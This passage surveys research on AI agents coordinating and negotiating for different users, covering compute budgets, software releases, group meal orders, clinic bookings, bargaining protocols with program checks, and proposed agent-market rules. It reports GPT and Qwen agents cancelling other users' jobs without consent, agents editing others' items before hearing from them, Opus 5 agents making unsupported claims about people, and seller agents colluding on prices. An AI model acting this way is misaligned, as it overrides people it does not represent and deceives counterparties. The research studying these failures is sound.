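In one of the computing scenarios, four researchers share a budget of 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model produces, but their 92 jobs need 288 million. Nadia's 40 jobs will provide evidence for Monday's launch review. Viktor wants to run ten experiments for a paper, and the later ones are worth less than the first. Omar's 40 jobs are routine checks, and Rosa says hers can wait until Friday.

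All the jobs start automatically. At their planned rates they use 320,000 tokens a minute, so the budget lasts a little over five hours, but nearly all of them need 15 hours to finish. If no agent stops any jobs, the group uses up the whole budget and completes almost none of them. One sensible plan is to run all of Nadia's jobs (72 million tokens) and five of Viktor's (27 million) and cancel the rest.

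When agents could not message one another, Opus 5 agents achieved 7% of the maximum value and Sonnet 5 agents achieved 2%. Messages helped, but many agents never acted, especially in larger groups. The share of agents that took any action fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen with Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6-sol. The larger groups had different scenarios, so size may not explain the whole drop.

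GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher on total value than other runs of the same scenario, so scoring by total value rewarded agents for overriding people they did not represent.

Paliskara and colleagues then added a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. They prompted it to put the budget where it would do the most good, rather than aim for equal shares, and to commit to a plan within fifteen minutes. Groups with a lead did better than groups without one at every group size, by 13 to 57 percentage points of the maximum. This was true even when the lead could only give advice, so the benefit did not depend on taking control away from the users' agents.

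With an added instruction to rank jobs strictly by value, the groups of four and eight also beat the single coordinator. This comparison favours the lead, because the coordinator's prompt ended only with "Do your best for everyone".

### Leadership without priorities

The software release task separates the effect of having a leader from the effect of knowing the priorities. Four users each want a fix released before a deadline, and their agents share the machines that test the fixes. In the hardest scenario, the only machine is available for 105 minutes but testing all four fixes takes 130, so the best plan drops the least important fix. The table shows the value of the fixes released as a share of the value the best plan would achieve.

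| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinator | 79% | 79% |
| Separate agents | 65% | 55% |
| Separate agents and a lead without guidance | 38% | 44% |
| Agents know the release manager's priorities, no lead | 97% | 67% |
| The same, and the lowest-priority agent must stand down | 83% | 95% |
| Lead and agents know the priorities | 45% | 67% |
| The same, and the lead announces at once which fix is out | 95% | 96% |

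A lead without guidance made results worse, perhaps because the agents spent limited time waiting for it. Even a lead that knew the priorities helped Opus 5 little until it also said which fix to drop. The last four rows come from only four or five runs each, so the smaller differences between them mean little, but both models did very well once someone had said explicitly which fix to drop.

Making the cut requires one agent to give up its user's request, in this scenario Owen's request that some examples in the documentation display correctly. His agent can drop the request without betraying him, because he and the other three users work on the same release, and its manager has authority over all of them. A buyer and a seller from different companies have no such manager. Paliskara and colleagues caution that a lead will not always be available when agents from different users happen to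 meet.

### An order placed before the messages arrived

The group meals failed for a different reason. In one scenario, four colleagues share a $92 dinner budget. Darius has coeliac disease, and he asks in his notes that the team not spend the budget on a certified gluten-free main course for him, because two gluten-free side dishes are enough. An order that respects this costs $91.90, including everyone else's meal.

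In 94% to 99% of completed orders across all the meal and trip scenarios, someone had sent the special request to the agent that placed the order. But in only 47% to 67% of cases was the message in that agent's prompt when it ordered. Messages arrived between turns, so an agent could pay before it saw a message that was already waiting. The order met the request 56% to 68% of the time when the request was in the prompt, and 19% to 36% of the time when it wasn't.

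The researchers repeated failed runs with a program that blocked payment while the agent had unread messages. The request survived in 73% of these runs with Opus 5 and 62% with Sonnet 5. Because some failed runs would succeed on a second try anyway, they also repeated them unchanged, and the figures were 46% and 30%. Allowing only a designated lead to pay gave 47% and 29%, no real improvement over the unchanged runs.

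The contrast with the computing budget makes sense, because there every agent could see all the jobs on a shared dashboard, and the group lacked a decision about what to cancel. With the meals, anyone who knew the request could decide easily, but a lead with unread messages did not know it.

Adding written rules to the prompts helped, but much less than the coordinator did. With house rules against paying early and against changing other people's items without asking, the request survived in 58% of fresh runs with Opus 5 (up from 44%) and 61% with Sonnet 5 (up from 37%). Over 90% of the harmful edits to another user's items still came before any message from that user's agent, although the rules for meals forbade this. A program that blocks an action doesn't depend on the agent remembering the rule.

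Agents can also fail when they have all the facts. In the clinic, a patient on the blood thinner warfarin calls to move next week's blood test. His daughter calls another agent about her inhaler and mentions that a dentist has put her father on an antibiotic, which means he needs the test today. When facts arrived in pieces like this and Opus 5 agents failed to book a patient in time, at least one agent had all the facts by the end of the run in 80% of cases. Often the agents booked a later day when they should have moved a routine appointment. Opus 5 agents did better without direct messages (81% compared with 70% in matched runs), since they could still read one another's notes on the patients' records.

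Telling agents not to send urgent patients elsewhere, to act on what relatives say, and to book before ending the call raised the success rate from 71% to 95% with Opus 5 and from 65% to 92% with Sonnet 5. These agents then did better than the coordinators, which did not receive the instructions. Similar advice on using trust scores raised agreement among Grok agents in the five-party game.

### What a program can check

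The block on unread messages works because a program can tell whether a message is unread. Albayaydh and Zhao try to extend this kind of check to bargaining itself. They start from Agent2Agent, a standard Google introduced for messages between agents with different owners. It governs how messages travel but not whether a negotiation is fair or efficient.

In their bargaining protocol, an agent can send only an offer, an acceptance or a notice that it is leaving. Each offer states a share of every issue and a turn number. A program between the two agents reads each message first:

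- It sends back a message that breaks a firm rule, for example by skipping a turn, claiming shares that add up to more than the whole, or changing the deadline.
- It marks a suspicious message but passes it on, for example an offer that is worse for the sender than its previous one.
- It records everything for later inspection.

Marking an offer as worse for the sender cannot show whether the agent made a mistake, because such offers are often ordinary concessions. The protocol also bars an agent from lowering its own demand two turns in a row without giving a reason, a rule that would apply even to a buyer that is compromising with the seller gradually.

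Albayaydh and Zhao tested the protocol on two small Llama models, each bargaining with a copy of itself. Two agents divided 100 units each of goods A and B. In the basic version, the first agent values A at 2 points a unit and B at 1, and the second values A at 1 and B at 2. If each agent takes all of the good it prefers, they get a combined 400 points, the maximum. If they split both goods equally, they get 300, or 75% of the maximum. The table covers the deals completed in 30 negotiations per condition.

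| Model | Rules | Share of the maximum | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free conversation | 75.3% | 10.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed message types | 75.8% | 15.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed message types and checks | 78.2% | 8.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free conversation | 76.1% | 9.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed message types | 83.5% | 6.6 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed message types and checks | 82.8% | 5.8 points |

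Fixed message types clearly helped Llama 4 Scout find better trades, but the smaller model stayed close to an equal split. The checks did not significantly raise the average for either model. Albayaydh and Zhao emphasise that the checks made both models' results more consistent. The drop in variation for the smaller model is unlikely to be due to chance, but the drop for Llama 4 Scout (from 6.6 to 5.8 points) could easily be.

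Fixed message types also brought the agreement rate to 100%, though there was little room for improvement. The 8B model had appeared to fail in three of its 30 free conversations, but when the researchers read the transcripts, they found that two had ended in agreements their program had missed.

In one sealed-bid auction with three bidders, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Each bidder first sends a code computed from its bid and a secret number, then reveals the bid and the number after bidding closes. A program can recompute the code to catch anyone who has changed a bid, but it cannot check whether the bid was honest, because only the bidder knows what the item is worth to it.

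In this auction, the 8B model almost never bid its exact value, yet the item always went to the bidder who valued it most. If the values are 90, 65 and 40 and the others bid honestly, any winning bid in the observed range of 75 to 100 leads to the same price of 65, because the winner pays the second-highest bid. Inexact bids can lose money against a closer rival. A bidder who offers 100 for an item worth 90 would pay 95 if someone else bid 95.

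Albayaydh and Zhao also acknowledge that their program cannot detect manipulation in ordinary language if the message is otherwise valid. For example, a seller could attach a false story about another buyer to a legal offer. They also have no working test with more than two bargainers. In a task where three agents had six rounds to agree unanimously on who would do which of five jobs, only 1 of 24 attempts succeeded, and they ran out of computing quota before they could run the task with the checks.

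A simpler check would be for a principal to run a program that uses its score table to block any acceptance of a deal scoring below its threshold. This would have stopped the bad agreements that GPT-5.4-Mini agents reached in the five-party game, and it would not need the other parties' cooperation.

### Proposed rules for markets of agents

Rules for a single negotiation do nothing about differences in wealth between the people the agents represent. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, propose rules for whole markets of agents. They report no experiments.

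The central proposal is to give every user the same amount of a special currency, which their agents would use to bid for shared resources such as computing time. An agent could also pay another to give way. Suppose two travellers have 100 credits each and want the same beach flat. One pays the other 40 credits to take a flat in town instead, which leaves the first with 60 credits and the second with 140.

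Tomašev and colleagues judge such an outcome by Ronald Dworkin's envy test, which is met when no user prefers another's share, counting unspent currency as part of each share. If the second traveller would still prefer the beach flat and 60 credits, the payment was too small. The payment gives an agent a reason to concede, one its principal can accept, and the principal can later spend the credits on something that matters more.

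Proposed rules to support trust would have agents build reputations, carry credentials and register before trading, and would have someone monitor the market. Agents might negotiate far more often than people do, so even a small advantage in each deal could add up.

Tomašev and colleagues raise two objections to their own auction. People without agents would have no say in it, and a more capable agent could use the same currency better. Anthropic's office market supports the second objection, since every participant had the same budget but the stronger model still got better prices.

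### What an agent owes the other side

All these rules bear on how an agent should represent its principal. It should press the principal's case, but people disagree about whether it also owes the other side honesty or a fair result.

In October 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had asked law firms for advice. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) describes the question as how lawyers defend a client without crushing the opposing party. According to 凤凰网, a person familiar with the work said that Anthropic was studying "negotiation norms" for models that deal with one another. The company declined to comment, so the account relies on unnamed sources.

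*AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish account of the same report, describes some of the options. A user might sign a document, much like a power of attorney, that sets out the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Anthropic is also weighing how often an agent should check with its user and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". Its own coding agents were too suspicious of one another, while the students in the grant negotiation were not suspicious enough.

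One argument for full loyalty to the principal is that the other side has its own representative. If only one agent softens its demands, its principal gets a worse deal, often without finding out. The agent is also giving away something that belongs to its principal. Agents often misjudge what the other side values, which makes them poor judges of what would be fair. A general rule to be fair would therefore replace the principal's wishes with the model's guess, or its developer's view, of what is fair.

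Supporters of limits can answer that loyalty doesn't justify everything. The sellers in Anthropic's pricing game served their principals well by agreeing on minimum prices, but at the expense of buyers who had no part in the talks. Lying also damages more than one deal, because if agents often invent competing offers, nobody has reason to believe a true one, and parties lose trades that depend on trust. Even without any instruction to deceive, Opus 5 agents in the group orders of Paliskara and colleagues made at least one unsupported claim about a person in 58% of runs, as judged by another copy of the model.

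Much of the disagreement becomes easier to handle if honesty and fairness are treated separately. Suppose a buyer would pay up to 100 and the seller's cost is 70. An honest agent for the buyer can open at 72, refuse to reveal its limit and settle at 75 if the seller agrees, but it can't invent a rival offer of 71. An agent with a duty of fairness might have to aim for 85, which costs its principal 10 more. It is reasonable to require honesty of every agent, because an honest agent can still bargain hard. The principal should decide whether the agent is generous, since the principal pays for it, and the signed document that Anthropic has considered would be a natural place to do so.

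A defender of full loyalty could object that an honesty rule helps whoever breaks it, because a program cannot detect most lies. This objection is strong when strangers meet once, but weaker when agents meet repeatedly and remember who misled them, or when a seller can attach proof of a competing offer.

Colliander reports how much principals lost when their agents showed restraint in a book swap that Anthropic ran with 201 employees. Anthropic told half the agents to be ruthless and the other half to help make sure that everyone got a book they liked. The ruthless agents did better by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while moving from Haiku to Opus improved results by about six times as much. Principals in that market lost very little by having considerate agents. But the participants were colleagues exchanging books, and the gap could be larger when one side can take most of a large surplus.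 The small gap might also mean that the two instructions barely changed what the agents did.

Colliander cites an MIT Sloan summary of the large prompt competition, in which warm agents consistently did better than cold and ruthless ones. An agent can be warm and still refuse to lower its price, so this is better evidence for courtesy than for concessions.

Anthropic's researchers compare agents with human representatives, for whom good intentions are not enough. An American stockbroker must seek the best available price for a client, and brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that agents may need a similar certificate, along with a test of whether the agent has understood its client. Checking with the user more often would also catch some misunderstandings, but it would interrupt someone who wanted to delegate the task.

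The comparison with brokers also creates a problem for the companies that supply the agents. If an agent must seek the best available price, a company that knows its cheaper model gets worse deals would have to consider whether that model can meet the standard. The problem is harder when the buyer and seller both use the same company's agents, because giving one customer a better model may mean a worse price for the other.
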